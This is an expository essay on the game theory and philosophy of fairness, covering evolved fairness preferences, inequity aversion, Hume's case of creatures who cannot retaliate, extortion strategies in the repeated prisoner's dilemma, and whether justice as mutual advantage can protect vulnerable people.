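If half the population is constrained, constraint is advantageous only when constrained agents are more than 2.5 times as likely to recognize each other (probability $p$) as to be taken in by a cheat (probability $q$). If only a tenth is constrained, the ratio must exceed 6.5. With $p$ at 80% and $q$ at 20%, constraint is advantageous once more than a fifth of the population practises it. If nobody can tell constrained agents from cheats, $p$ equals $q$ and constraint is never advantageous.

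Even when the condition holds, an agent may abandon a disposition to be fair when the time comes to act on it. *Emotions as strategic signals* interprets Frank's theory as a version of constrained maximisation, open to the same criticism as Gauthier's. By the time Ben has the twenty coins, his honest face has already got him the loan, and repaying Ann will gain him nothing more. If he can still reconsider, and cares only about coins, he will keep them. The disposition therefore has to be one he can't drop when it becomes inconvenient. Guilt is a reasonable candidate because people can't easily switch it off, but a policy that Ben adopted by calculation is less convincing.

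Koons also points out that being trustworthy is not the same as being fair. A trustworthy person might keep any agreement, including one that gives them a pittance. Gauthier calls people who will join any scheme that leaves them better off "broad compliers", and people who will join only if they get at least a fair share "narrow compliers". He argues that broad compliers invite exploitation, so it is rational to be a narrow complier.

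Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman replied that broad compliers, who accept unfair terms, can free-ride on narrow compliers, who refuse them. The refusals deter greed, which benefits broad compliers, who can also do business with the greedy people who remain. In one of Koons's examples, a person who insists on fair terms gets 2 if the other person also insists and 0 otherwise. A person who accepts any terms gets 3 if the other person insists and 1 otherwise, so accepting is better in both cases. Koons's remedy is to boycott the people who accept unfair terms, the people who deal with them, and so on. Insisting on fairness then yields 3 when the other person also insists, while accepting any terms yields only 1.

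The boycott works in theory, but it requires everyone to know a great deal about who deals with whom. It also requires them to agree on what share is fair, and Koons notes that a version of the boycott could enforce any such agreement. A society in which light agents get 30% could use it to punish anyone who gave them more.

### When selection acts on preferences

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach, in which people choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, but those preferences spread according to material payoffs, such as food or money. A responder who hates unfair deals may be happier refusing one coin out of ten than accepting it. Whether that preference spreads depends on the lost coin and any better offers the responder gets for being hard to please, not on the responder's happiness.

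Early results depended on people being able to see each other's preferences. *Egalitarianism and Evolution* (Torsell, 2026) reports that this was crucial in Güth and Yaari's study of the ultimatum game. Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler later found that people who punish low offers could survive in a simplified version of the game even when players knew only how common each type was. But in 2023, Jeong-Yoo Kim and Kyu-Min Lee found that in a variant of the Nash demand game, a dislike of inequality evolved if players knew their partner's type, and that this result did not hold when they were uncertain.

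In their literature review, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2019) conclude that pure selfishness is unstable in virtually all games if people know each other's preferences. But if preferences are private and a large population mixes at random, selection favours selfishness.

However, visible preferences can succeed without being fair. Suppose everyone can see that Ann would rather have nothing than accept fewer than seven slices of a ten-slice cake. A selfish partner will ask for three, so Ann's greed benefits her until she meets someone equally stubborn. Spite can help people for similar reasons. So if people can read each other's motives, we should expect many of them not to be selfish, but we can't conclude that they will be fair.

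There is also a way for unselfish preferences to spread when nobody can see them. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, consider people who partly ask themselves what would happen if everyone acted as they do, an idea they take from Immanuel Kant. Let $\pi(x,y)$ be the payoff from playing $x$ against a partner who plays $y$. Such a person tries to maximize

$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x),$$

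where $\kappa$ is the "degree of morality". At 0 the person is selfish. At 1 the person does whatever would work best if the partner did it too, which in the cake problem means asking for five slices.

Alger and Weibull prove that selection favours a degree of morality equal to $\sigma$, the probability that a member of a very rare type meets someone of their own type, which would almost never happen by chance. Otherwise, a rare newcomer meets an established member of the population, so the newcomer's average payoff has the same form as the expression above. If everyone already maximizes that expression, no newcomer can do better.

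In the earlier case, helping lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, so if both people help, each gains 2. Someone with degree of morality $\kappa$ therefore helps when $-(1-\kappa) + 2\kappa > 0$, or when $\kappa$ is greater than a third. Between siblings $\sigma$ is a half, so selection favours helping. Between strangers who meet at random $\sigma$ is 0, so selection favours not helping.

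The motive in this model is sincere, since these people act on it even when nobody can observe it. But the theorem assumes that everyone is equally likely to end up in either role, so it doesn't apply to a person who is always the one in need.

### A taste for equal shares

Torsell's model is interesting because it lets fair-minded people succeed without visible motives and without any tendency for like to meet like. Two players divide ten units by playing the Nash demand game, and each can ask for 2.5, 5 or 7.5. A selfish player cares only about units received. A fair-minded player subtracts a quarter of the difference between the two shares:

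$$u = \text{own share} - 0.25 \times |\text{own share} - \text{partner's share}|.$$

Getting 7.5 while the partner gets 2.5 is therefore worth 6.25 to a fair-minded player, and getting 2.5 while the partner gets 7.5 is worth 1.25. An even split is worth the full 5.

Each player spends a lifetime of 50 rounds with one randomly chosen partner, whose type they don't know. Players learn by fictitious play. They start with random beliefs about what the partner will ask for, and in every round they make the demand that looks best given those beliefs, then update their beliefs based on what the partner did. Torsell simulated 100,000 lifetimes for each pairing and recorded how many units the players collected on average. A pair that split evenly in every round would get 250 each.

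| | Selfish partner | Fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish player** | 228 | 223 |
| **Fair-minded player** | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded players collect more whichever type they meet. In a very large population where more successful types always grow faster, they will therefore take over from any starting share above zero. Under the replicator dynamics, with these figures, they would grow from 1% of the population to 99% in roughly 230 generations. Torsell also simulated 1,000 populations of 200 people each, and fair-minded players took over in 990 of them.

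Fair-minded players gain against selfish partners because they are less willing to accept a small share. Suppose a player expects the partner to ask for either 5 or 7.5. A selfish player gives in and asks for 2.5 once 7.5 seems more likely than not. A fair-minded player, who dislikes the gap as well as the small share, gives in only once 7.5 seems about 71% likely. Fair-minded players are also slightly less inclined to ask for 7.5 themselves, but this makes less difference. About 90% of mixed pairs split evenly. The fair-minded player got the larger share in 7% of pairs and the selfish player did in 2%, so part of the material gain from disliking inequality comes from unequal splits that favour the fair-minded player.

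Two fair-minded players settled into a stable pattern after fewer than three rounds on average, compared with about six for two selfish players, so they wasted fewer units on incompatible demands.

The result holds for stronger dislikes of inequality and for several other sets of demands. The advantage almost vanishes when the unequal demands are 4 and 6, where every pairing yields 222 or 223 units. Torsell cautions that the model makes no particular predictions about real populations, because it contains only two types of people and one kind of game. It leaves out people who resent getting less than others but enjoy getting more. They would be just as hard to exploit, and it isn't clear that fair-minded people would outcompete them.

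The players are also in equal positions, because they can make the same demands and neither has an alternative if they fail to agree. They choose each demand for the current round only, without considering how it might influence their partner later.

### Giving to someone who cannot refuse

Torsell's preferences come from a theory that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to explain experimental results. In their theory, many people are inequity averse: they dislike unequal outcomes and will give up money to avoid them. The formula has one penalty for having less than the other person and another for having more.

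The dictator game seems a good place to look for such a motive. One person divides a sum of money, and the other has to accept the division and can't retaliate. Christoph Engel's 2011 review of these experiments found that people still gave away about 28% on average. Fear of refusal can explain giving in the ultimatum game, but not here.

The theory does not fit these gifts very well. Giving away a coin costs the dictator one coin and narrows the gap with the recipient by two. The theory therefore predicts that a dictator whose penalty is more than half a coin per coin of advantage will split the money evenly, and that one with a smaller penalty will give nothing, but many real dictators give something in between.

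Torsell's fair-minded players have a penalty of only a quarter, so they would give nothing to a partner who could not refuse. Keeping all ten units is worth 7.5 to them, and splitting evenly is worth 5. Players with a penalty of 1 would give half. On Torsell's figures, they also collect more units than players with a penalty of a quarter, whoever the partner is. Selection in this model could therefore produce people who share with the powerless, but only as a side effect, because nobody in the model meets a powerless partner. If such meetings were common, a person who insisted on equality only with partners who could refuse would do better.

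Experience also seems to erode unselfish behaviour. Binmore and Shaked, in *Experimental Economics*, report that somewhat fewer than half of inexperienced subjects defect in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but around 90% do after about ten trials. They accept that social preferences are real, but argue that Fehr and Schmidt's data don't support their claims for inequity aversion. Like Gale and colleagues, they think people bring everyday norms to the laboratory, and they add that how the experimenter presents the game triggers one of these norms. People keep following the norm if doing so is close to an equilibrium, and otherwise drift towards selfish play.

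Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, answer that fair-minded people would also stop cooperating, because they don't want others to take advantage of them. Suppose someone loses half a point of satisfaction for every point of difference in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They prefer to cooperate with a cooperator, since 3 is more than $5 - 2.5$. But cooperating with a defector is worth $-2.5$, so they will cooperate only if they are at least 87.5% sure that their partner will too. With a threshold this high, a few selfish people could stop everyone from cooperating.

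Each side also objects that the other's theory could explain any result. Fehr and Schmidt object that Binmore and Shaked never say which norms exist or what triggers them. Shaked (2006), in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, objects that inequity aversion has so many adjustable parameters that it can predict outcomes ranging from competitive to cooperative. Catherine Eckel and Herbert Gintis defend the theory in *Blaming the messenger*, citing many experiments.

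The decline of cooperation can't settle this dispute, because both accounts predict it. The impunity game is a better test, because a proposer whom nobody can hurt has no reason to fear being exploited. A proposer who strongly dislikes being ahead should keep making fair offers there, yet every proposer ended up making self-interested offers. This result supports Binmore and Shaked, though it is a single experiment. The gifts in dictator games are good evidence that many people don't act selfishly when they have power over a stranger, but weaker evidence that they would keep giving once they were used to the situation.

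### Would a good calculator need to care?

A selfish player who knew Torsell's results could copy the fair-minded players by settling on 5 quickly and refusing to give in. That player would collect as many units as they do without caring about equality. In the model, selfish players fail to do this only because they can't plan.

Worse, a planner could bully a learner by demanding 7.5 until the learner gives in. If a selfish learner starts out thinking, with average confidence, that all three demands are equally likely, it would give in after about 25 rounds. The planner loses 5 units in each of those rounds and gains 2.5 in each later one, so it comes out ahead only if the relationship lasts more than about 75 rounds. A fair-minded learner with the same starting beliefs would hold out for about 75 rounds, and the relationship would have to last more than about 225. With a 50-round lifetime,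 the planner would split evenly with either learner. It behaves fairly only while that benefits it more, like the trader who was honest with regular suppliers and overcharged tourists.

A preference for fairness can help someone who is bad at judging the risks of cheating. People misjudge whether anyone is watching or whether they will meet the other person again, and being caught stealing once may lose them more than they gained from many undetected thefts. Someone who dislikes cheating avoids those mistakes. But this advantage shrinks as an agent gets better at judging the risks, and it might be close to nothing for a very capable agent.

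Better calculation does not help Ben to get the loan, however. If Ann can see that he will repay her only when it benefits him, she will keep her ten coins. So when others can read motives and a calculating person can't fake them, a sincere preference brings benefits that calculation can't. A selfish Ben who understood this would have a reason to become honest, if he knew how. He would gain from being unable to cheat people who have something to lend, but he would have no selfish reason to become honest with everyone. Gauthier's account likewise gives no rational reason for restraint towards people whose cooperation brings no benefit.

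## What happens to reciprocity when one party cannot retaliate?

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining forces with others who face the same threat. He thought this rough equality makes people enemies, since two people who want the same thing can each hope to get it. But it also gives them a reason to make peace, because nobody is strong enough to stay safe alone. He concluded that each person should give up the freedom to do anything they like to others, provided the others give it up too.

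This reasoning has much less force for someone with nothing to fear. Hobbes lists fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life among the motives for peace. An invulnerable party would have only the second, which gives it no reason to keep peace with people who add nothing to its comfort.

Hume considered the case Hobbes had ruled out. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they can't resist us, or make us feel their resentment, however badly we treat them. Hume thinks our humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would not "lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them". They would have no rights or property, and would have to hand over whatever we wanted unless our compassion held us back.

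Hume reaches this conclusion because he thinks justice binds us only insofar as it is useful. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need rules about property, and after a shipwreck people may grab whatever keeps them afloat. He expects justice to spread from families to whole societies, and then to relations between societies, as people become more useful to each other. Rules protecting the powerless creatures would be useless, in his view, because breaking them would never inconvenience us.

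Rules of justice would be very useful to the creatures, however. Hume says that justice serves public utility, so his argument works only if the creatures are not part of the public. *Hume on Resentment* accurately describes them as rational enough to obey orders and resent them, but neither parties to the conventions of justice nor beneficiaries of those conventions.

Hume thought that we have duties of humanity toward those who cannot retaliate, so we may not treat them however we like. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, argues that these duties can be just as strict as Hume's duties of justice. For example, a father's duty to look after his children is as strict as a debtor's duty to repay a loan. The two kinds of duty come from different feelings. People naturally sympathize with a child in need, but they respect property and promises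 because they see the value of the general rule.

Hume's examples suggest that humanity is not very reliable protection. He thinks animals are plainly in the position of his imagined creatures, who are too weak to retaliate. Europeans, he writes, were tempted to think the same of American Indians, and abandoned both justice and humanity towards them. He adds that men in many countries had reduced women to something like slavery, though he thought women could usually break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion. In both human cases, the stronger side judged who was too weak to count, and it had an obvious interest in the answer.

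In a passage of *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that Sugden quotes, Gauthier accepts that a morality based on mutual advantage doesn't match all our ordinary duties. He writes that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He is acknowledging a limit of his theory, not recommending that anyone mistreat them. Other philosophers have tried to show that rules based on mutual advantage can protect such people, but the problem is easy to reproduce in a repeated game.

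### When retaliation stops hurting

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat to stop cooperating works if the cheat loses enough in later rounds. Suppose that both sides still earn 3 points a round by cooperating, and that a cheat still gets 5 points once. But now let the strong side get $P_s$ points a round after cooperation ends, where $P_s$ may be more than the usual 1 point. The strong side might have other partners, for example, or be well protected against anything the weak side does. It has a reason to keep cooperating when

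$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-P_s}.$$

The strong side gains 2 points immediately by cheating. The table shows how long the relationship has to last for later losses to outweigh this gain. In the third column, the discount factor represents only the chance of another round.

| Strong side's payoff after cooperation ends | Loss per round | Further rounds it must expect | Required discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
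| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0 | no number is enough | none below 1 |

The weak side still falls to 1 point when cooperation ends, so its threshold stays at 0.5. It may be willing to continue on equal terms even when its partner isn't.

When equal terms no longer keep the strong side cooperating, the weak side can usually preserve cooperation by offering more. Suppose both sides have a discount factor of 0.8, and the weak side makes a payment at the end of every round in which both have cooperated. If the strong side cheats, it gets 5 points and no payment that round, then $P_s$ points in each later round, for a discounted average of $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8P_s$ points a round. When $P_s$ is 3, this average is 3.4, compared with 3 from cooperating without a payment, so the weak side must pay at least 0.4 a round to keep the strong side cooperating.

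The weak side will give up at most 1.2 of its 3 points a round, because it could cheat too and get $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.8$ points a round.

| Strong side's payoff after cooperation ends | Smallest payment that works | Strong side gets | Weak side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or less | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 3.5 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| More than 4 | none | – | – |

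Equal terms fail once the strong side can get more than 2.5 points without the weak side, but some deal remains possible until the strong side can get more than 4. When it can get 3 points alone, any payment from the weak side between 0.4 and 1.2 points is an equilibrium. The weak side does best by paying the minimum, but the strong side will presumably hold out for more.

The weak side can secure cooperation in this way only if it can withhold what it offers in return. Hume's creatures might be productive, but their masters could take what they produced. Likewise, a captive worker may be very useful to an owner and get almost nothing, unless the worker can slow down or escape. So a person's usefulness gives the strong a reason to be fair only if the person can stop being useful.

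### When partners have different amounts to withhold

In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied a game in which each player receives an income every round and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. Each contribution is multiplied by the contributor's productivity, and the players share the pot equally. With two players and a productivity of 1.6, a player who contributes one token gets 0.8 tokens back and gives the other player 0.8.

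Let $e_i$ and $e_j$ be the two players' incomes, and $r_i$ and $r_j$ their productivities. Both can keep contributing everything in equilibrium only if

$$\delta\,\frac{r_j e_j}{2} \ge \left(1-\frac{r_i}{2}\right)e_i,$$

and if the same holds with the players swapped. The right-hand side is what player $i$ saves by keeping this round's income. The left-hand side is what $i$ receives from $j$'s contribution, discounted by one round. A rich player saves a lot by withholding, and a poor partner has little to withhold in return.

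If both players have a productivity of 1.6, the required discount factor is 0.25 when their incomes are equal and 0.75 when one has three times as much as the other. Once one has four times as much, no amount of patience is enough. Hauser and colleagues prove more generally that full cooperation is impossible at any discount factor if one player's share of total income is too large.

Some inequality can help, though, if players differ in productivity. Suppose one has a productivity of 1.9 and the other 1.3. The more productive player loses only 0.05 by contributing a token, while the less productive player loses 0.35 and is therefore more tempted to stop. Shifting income to the more productive player reduces this temptation, because the less productive player then gains less by stopping and loses more if the partner stops in response. Cooperation requires the least patience when the more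 productive player has about 69% of the total income. The discount factor then needs to be only 0.17, compared with 0.37 under equal incomes. The pot also grows more when more of the tokens are multiplied by 1.9.

Hauser and colleagues tested this by pairing 436 people online. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, and after that the game had a 50% chance of continuing after every round. The last column of the table gives the discount factor that the formula requires in each of the five conditions.

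| Condition | Shares of income | Productivities | Required discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50% and 50% | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal incomes | 75% and 25% | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivity | 50% and 50% | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Aligned inequality | 75% and 25% | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Misaligned inequality | 25% and 75% | 1.9 and 1.3 | none below 1 |

Aligned inequality, where the more productive player was also richer, produced the largest gains. The richer player earned more, but the poorer one earned about as much as players did when only productivity differed. When only incomes differed, both players, especially the richer one, contributed less than under full equality, and contributions declined over time.

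Under misaligned inequality, the richer player contributed far less than the poorer one. This is not surprising, because the richer player would have received only 72.5 tokens a round if both had contributed everything, compared with 75 if neither had contributed. In about one round in eight, both players gave 25 tokens, which was all of the poorer player's income but only a third of the richer player's. In the aligned condition, most of the richer players gave the same proportion as their partners. So people can agree to contribute equally but disagree about whether that means equal amounts or equal shares of income, and in the misaligned condition many of the richer players used the measure that let them contribute less.

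The experiment is good evidence that cooperation depends on what each player can withhold. It is weaker evidence about the terms unequal players would agree on, because the rules split the pot equally and the richer player could not ask for a larger share. Every player also had some power, since even the poorest had 25 tokens to withhold.

### Strategies that prey on the harmless

A player's strategy can exploit weaker parties even if the player doesn't know who is weak. Suppose Ann and Ben both play win-stay lose-shift, repeating a move only if it earned at least 3 points, while Cal always cooperates. Ann cooperates with each of them in round 1, then defects by accident in round 2. The table shows Ann's points first.

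| Round | Ann and Ben | Ann and Cal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both cooperate: 3, 3 | both cooperate: 3, 3 |
| 2 | Ann defects by accident: 5, 0 | Ann defects by accident: 5, 0 |
| 3 | both defect: 1, 1 | Ann defects: 5, 0 |
| 4 | both cooperate: 3, 3 | Ann defects: 5, 0 |
| 5 | both cooperate: 3, 3 | Ann defects: 5, 0 |

Ann learns not to defect against Ben because Ben retaliates. Cal responds with kindness, so Ann learns that defecting earns her more points and keeps doing it until she or Cal makes another mistake. If mistakes are rare and equally likely whether a player means to cooperate or defect, Ann spends about half of a long game exploiting Cal. She averages 4 points a round, more than she gets with Ben, and Cal averages 1.5.

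According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, win-stay lose-shift can outperform tit for tat partly because it exploits unconditional cooperators. Tit for tat does not exploit them. If a tit-for-tat player defected against an unconditional cooperator by accident, it would copy the other player's cooperation in the next round.

The philosopher Peter Danielson designed a strategy to exploit people like Cal. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he ran tournaments between simple programs he called moral robots. The programs could read each other's strategies before they played, as Philipps (1994) explains in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*. Gauthier's constrained maximiser would cooperate with anyone who was going to cooperate. Danielson saw no rational reason to cooperate with someone who would cooperate anyway, so his "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only with those who would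 otherwise defect. Philipps compares two merchants, one who charges every customer a reasonable price and one who does so only if the customer haggles.

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a moral monster. Danielson defended it on the grounds that unconditional cooperators help cheats survive, much as rabbits feed foxes. A farmer can get rid of the foxes by killing the rabbits, and he argued that a society that stops supporting its most trusting members will eventually get rid of the people who prey on them. Philipps objects that the argument looks very different when it concerns real people. By the same logic, a country could expel asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis would have nobody to attack.

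Danielson's defence also assumes that people can choose to stop being harmless. A trusting customer who keeps paying too much may learn to haggle, but Hume's creatures could not learn to retaliate. Exploiting them would leave them just as tempting to a cheat and would only add another exploiter. The reciprocal cooperator also gains from exploitation whether or not the defence holds, since it would take advantage of Cal even in a world without cheats.

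Ann can even exploit a partner who is able to retaliate, if he adapts without considering how she might respond. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that let one player fix the relationship between the two players' long-run scores. Suppose Ann chooses each move at random, with a chance of cooperating that depends on the previous round:

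| What happened in the previous round | Chance that Ann cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Ann cooperated and Ben defected | 1/2 |
| Ann defected and Ben cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

However Ben plays, their average scores will then satisfy

$$s_{\text{Ann}} - 1 = 3\,(s_{\text{Ben}} - 1).$$

Mutual defection earns each player 1 point, and Ann gains three times as much above that as Ben does. Ben's best response is to cooperate in every round. Ann then defects in four rounds out of eleven and averages 3.73 points to his 1.91. Press and Dyson simulated a similar strategy against a partner who kept making small changes that raised his own score. In every run, the extortioner reached her maximum possible score.

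Ben can fight back by always defecting. Both would then end up with 1 point a round, so he would lose 0.91 and Ann would lose 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game. It works if Ann notices and settles for a smaller advantage, but if she never changes her strategy, Ben loses points and gains nothing. There is also a limit to how much Ann can demand, because Ben's reward for cooperating shrinks towards zero as she demands a larger multiple.

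Extortion does worse as it becomes more common, because two extortioners who play each other both end up with 1 point. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that extortioners can avoid this if they recognize each other, but that their advantage is short-lived because other players evolve ways to defeat the recognition. This is less reassuring when a strong group extorts from a visibly weaker one, because members of the strong group can recognize each other by their power, which their victims would find hard to fake.

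Even as an extortioner, Ann cooperates with Ben in seven rounds out of eleven, because he could stop cooperating. She has no such reason to cooperate with Cal, who cannot defect. She could defect in every round, taking 5 points each time and leaving him with none. A player able to defect could guarantee themselves at least 1 point per round.

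## Can rules based on mutual advantage protect those who contribute nothing?

Cal couldn't withhold his cooperation, but he had something to offer. Infants and people with very severe disabilities may have little to offer. If the rules of justice are those that benefit every participant, it isn't obvious why such people should count as participants.

Eriksson (2024), in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* ("Justice as mutual advantage"), imagines five people who grow tomatoes together. One is bad at weeding and another at watering, but together they harvest far more than they could separately. A stranger who took no part can ask for some tomatoes, but can hardly call it unjust if the growers refuse. That seems right if the stranger preferred to do something else, but much less so if they wanted to help, were unable to, and have no other way to get food.

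Philosophers call this problem the vulnerability objection. Stark (2009) explains in *Contractarianism and cooperation* that it is especially serious for theories that treat justice as a bargain. In these theories, people accept rules because they would be worse off without them, but people who are far stronger than everyone else would not be worse off. Since these theories also hold that nobody owes anyone justice until there is an agreement, people left out of the agreement can't complain that their exclusion was unjust.

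The objection also applies to people who contribute something but take out more than they put in, because a self-interested group has a reason to exclude them too.

### A game of givers and receivers

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf (2011) thinks the objection relies on an assumption that theories of mutual advantage can drop. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, he calls it the Contribution Requirement, under which only people who can and do contribute have a claim to a share of what cooperation produces. These theories do need people to expect good treatment if they follow the rules and bad treatment if they break them, but that leaves open how to treat someone who can neither follow nor break them.

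Vanderschraaf's Provider–Recipient game is meant to show that self-interested people could include someone who contributes nothing. In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) describes a version with no fixed last round, in which people meet a new partner each round and are assigned roles at random.

| Role | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| Provider | Produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the recipient |
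| Active recipient | Accepts the offer, or refuses it and destroys the good |
| Inactive recipient | Nothing except receive what the provider gives |

A provider who meets an active recipient is therefore playing the ultimatum game, and one who meets an inactive recipient is playing the dictator game. To get providers to share in both cases, Vanderschraaf supposes that everyone follows a rule based on guilt and innocence:

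- People start out innocent, and become guilty by offering an innocent person less than half.
- Providers offer half to innocent recipients, active or not, and nothing to guilty ones.
- Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and refuse any offer from a guilty one, however generous.

Everyone can gain from sharing, even though it only moves goods from one person to another, because half a loaf does more good to someone with no bread than to someone who already has the other half. Suppose that satisfaction grows with the square root of a person's share, so that a whole good is worth 1, half is worth about 0.71 and nothing is worth 0. Suppose also that each person is a provider in 50% of rounds, an active recipient in 30% and an inactive one in 20%.

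| Custom | Average satisfaction per round |
|---|---|
| Providers share with everyone | 0.71 |
| Providers share only with active recipients | 0.62 |
| Providers keep everything | 0.50 |

A provider who meets an inactive recipient can still gain 0.29 by keeping the whole good, but is then guilty. Nobody shares with them when they are a recipient, and active recipients refuse their offers. They get something only when they are a provider and meet an inactive recipient, which happens in one round in five, so they average 0.20 a round instead of 0.71. With these numbers, sharing is the better choice if the discount factor is at least 0.37.

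A recipient who refuses a generous offer from a guilty provider gives something up, and the rule as Eriksson describes it has no penalty for accepting. This is a weak point, but the threat of losing other people's help would be enough to sustain sharing even without these refusals. If active recipients accepted every offer from guilty providers, a guilty person would average 0.50 a round, and sharing would still be the better choice with a discount factor of at least 0.59.

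The inactive recipient does nothing to enforce the rules. Other people do all the punishing, and they must find out how a provider treated someone who may be unable to tell them.

Vanderschraaf also considers a person who meets only inactive recipients whenever they are a provider. According to Eriksson, if this person is inactive more than 29.29% of the time, they do better when providers share with everyone than when providers share only with active recipients. The square-root assumption gives the same figure. If this person is always either a provider or inactive, they get 0.71 every round when providers share with everyone. When providers share only with active recipients, they get 1 as a provider and nothing when inactive, which averages more than 0.71 only if they are inactive less than about 29% of the time.

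### People who never take a turn

So far, everyone in the example is sometimes a provider. Vanderschraaf thinks his result extends to people who never are, and Sugden uses a simpler game to show why it might. The game is based on a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workers took up a collection for any colleague who was too sick to work.

In each period, one randomly chosen worker is sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. Workers begin in good standing. They lose it if they fail to contribute for a sick colleague who is in good standing, and regain it the next time they make a required contribution. Workers in bad standing when they fall sick get nothing. Sugden adds vulnerable people by supposing that some members get sick as often as the others but can never contribute, and that under the rule they are always in good standing.

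Suppose a group has 20 contributors and five vulnerable members, and each contribution lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the sick person's by 3.

| Rule | Contributor's average gain per period | Vulnerable member's average gain per period |
|---|---|---|
| No collections | 0 | 0 |
| Collections for contributors only | 1.52 | 0 |
| Collections for everyone | 1.32 | 2.40 |

Under the last rule, a contributor who refuses to pay for a vulnerable colleague saves 1, but loses 57 if they fall sick in the next period. Paying is better as long as the discount factor is at least about 0.43. The other contributors are willing to enforce the rule because they punish someone by keeping their own money. With 20 vulnerable members instead of five, the required discount factor rises to about 0.69, and with 38 or more, contributors would do no better than with no collections at all.

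A rule that protects people who will never contribute can be an equilibrium among selfish contributors. But a rule of collecting only for contributors is also an equilibrium, and under it anyone can ignore a vulnerable colleague without losing good standing.

### Would contributors choose to include them?

Each contributor in the example does better by 0.2 per period when vulnerable members are left out. Eriksson's main objection is that, although people who are sometimes inactive gain from a rule that protects inactive people, they would gain even more from a rule that excluded those who are always inactive. She also points out that the right punishments can sustain almost any behaviour, as the folk theorem implies. A similar rule could make everyone hand half their goods to the local lord. Vanderschraaf therefore needs to explain why selfish people would punish those who neglect the vulnerable,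 and Eriksson thinks he hasn't explained this.

One possible answer is that everybody does contribute. Many disabled people contribute a great deal, and others could if workplaces were better designed, but a selfish majority would pay for better design only if it got back more than it spent. Some philosophers suggest that vulnerable people contribute love, trust or obedience to the law. Eriksson replies that disabled people are like everyone else, so some are not especially loving. If someone's food depended on making a provider feel loved, they could never risk being in a bad mood, and the provider could mistreat them freely. A selfish majority would have reason to reward obedience to the law only if the person could do serious damage by breaking it, and many of the most vulnerable people couldn't.

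Eriksson's later article gives two reasons why selfish contributors might still include people who are a net loss to them. They might be unable to identify those people, or keeping them out might use up more than it saves. In the example, the 20 contributors together save 4 per period by excluding their vulnerable colleagues, so they would include these colleagues if identifying who was permanently unable to contribute used up more than that. Eriksson doubts that either reason usually holds, because severe disabilities are often easy to recognize and a government can cancel a programme that exists to support people who have them.

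This objection is strong if people choose their rules by agreement, since contributors would presumably pick the rule that gives them 1.52. It is weaker if norms develop gradually. Once a group has the inclusive rule, a contributor who alone stops helping vulnerable colleagues ends up worse off, even though all the contributors would gain if they stopped together. The same inertia that kept light agents at 30% of the pie would then protect the weak. But contributors can talk to each other and vote, so this protection might not last once someone points out what they are giving up.

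Gradual development could also explain how a group came to have the inclusive rule. Sugden thinks it is a small mental step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Eriksson finds an evolutionary explanation promising. Keeping track of who was permanently unable to contribute may have been more trouble than it was worth for our ancestors, so people may have evolved a general tendency to share with those in need. That would explain why most of us think the vulnerable have a claim on us, but it gives no reason to agree to a selfish person who can now tell who is permanently unable to contribute.

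Eriksson also accuses Vanderschraaf of inconsistency. Vanderschraaf criticizes Gauthier for assuming that people respect property rights before they have agreed to anything, because this builds part of the moral conclusion into the starting point. Eriksson argues that if dropping the Contribution Requirement isn't in the contributors' interest, then someone who drops it to get a more acceptable result is also building in part of the conclusion. This objection seems right if Vanderschraaf wants to derive duties to the vulnerable from self-interest alone, but his game is enough if he only wants to show that such duties are compatible with self-interest.

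### Possible, guaranteed or likely

How much the game achieves depends on which objection it is meant to answer. Van Schoelandt (2022) distinguishes three objections in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*. Critics might think that a system of mutual advantage can't possibly protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, or that it probably won't protect them.

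Vanderschraaf's game refutes the claim that rules based on mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable, since one example is enough to do that. But Jeppe von Platz (2022) argues in *The silver bullet* that the critics want a guarantee, which no example could supply. On his reading, they object that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations, whereas the game shows only that concern for the vulnerable is possible in some. Van Schoelandt agrees that mutual advantage can't guarantee protection, and thinks its defenders must argue that such a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice.

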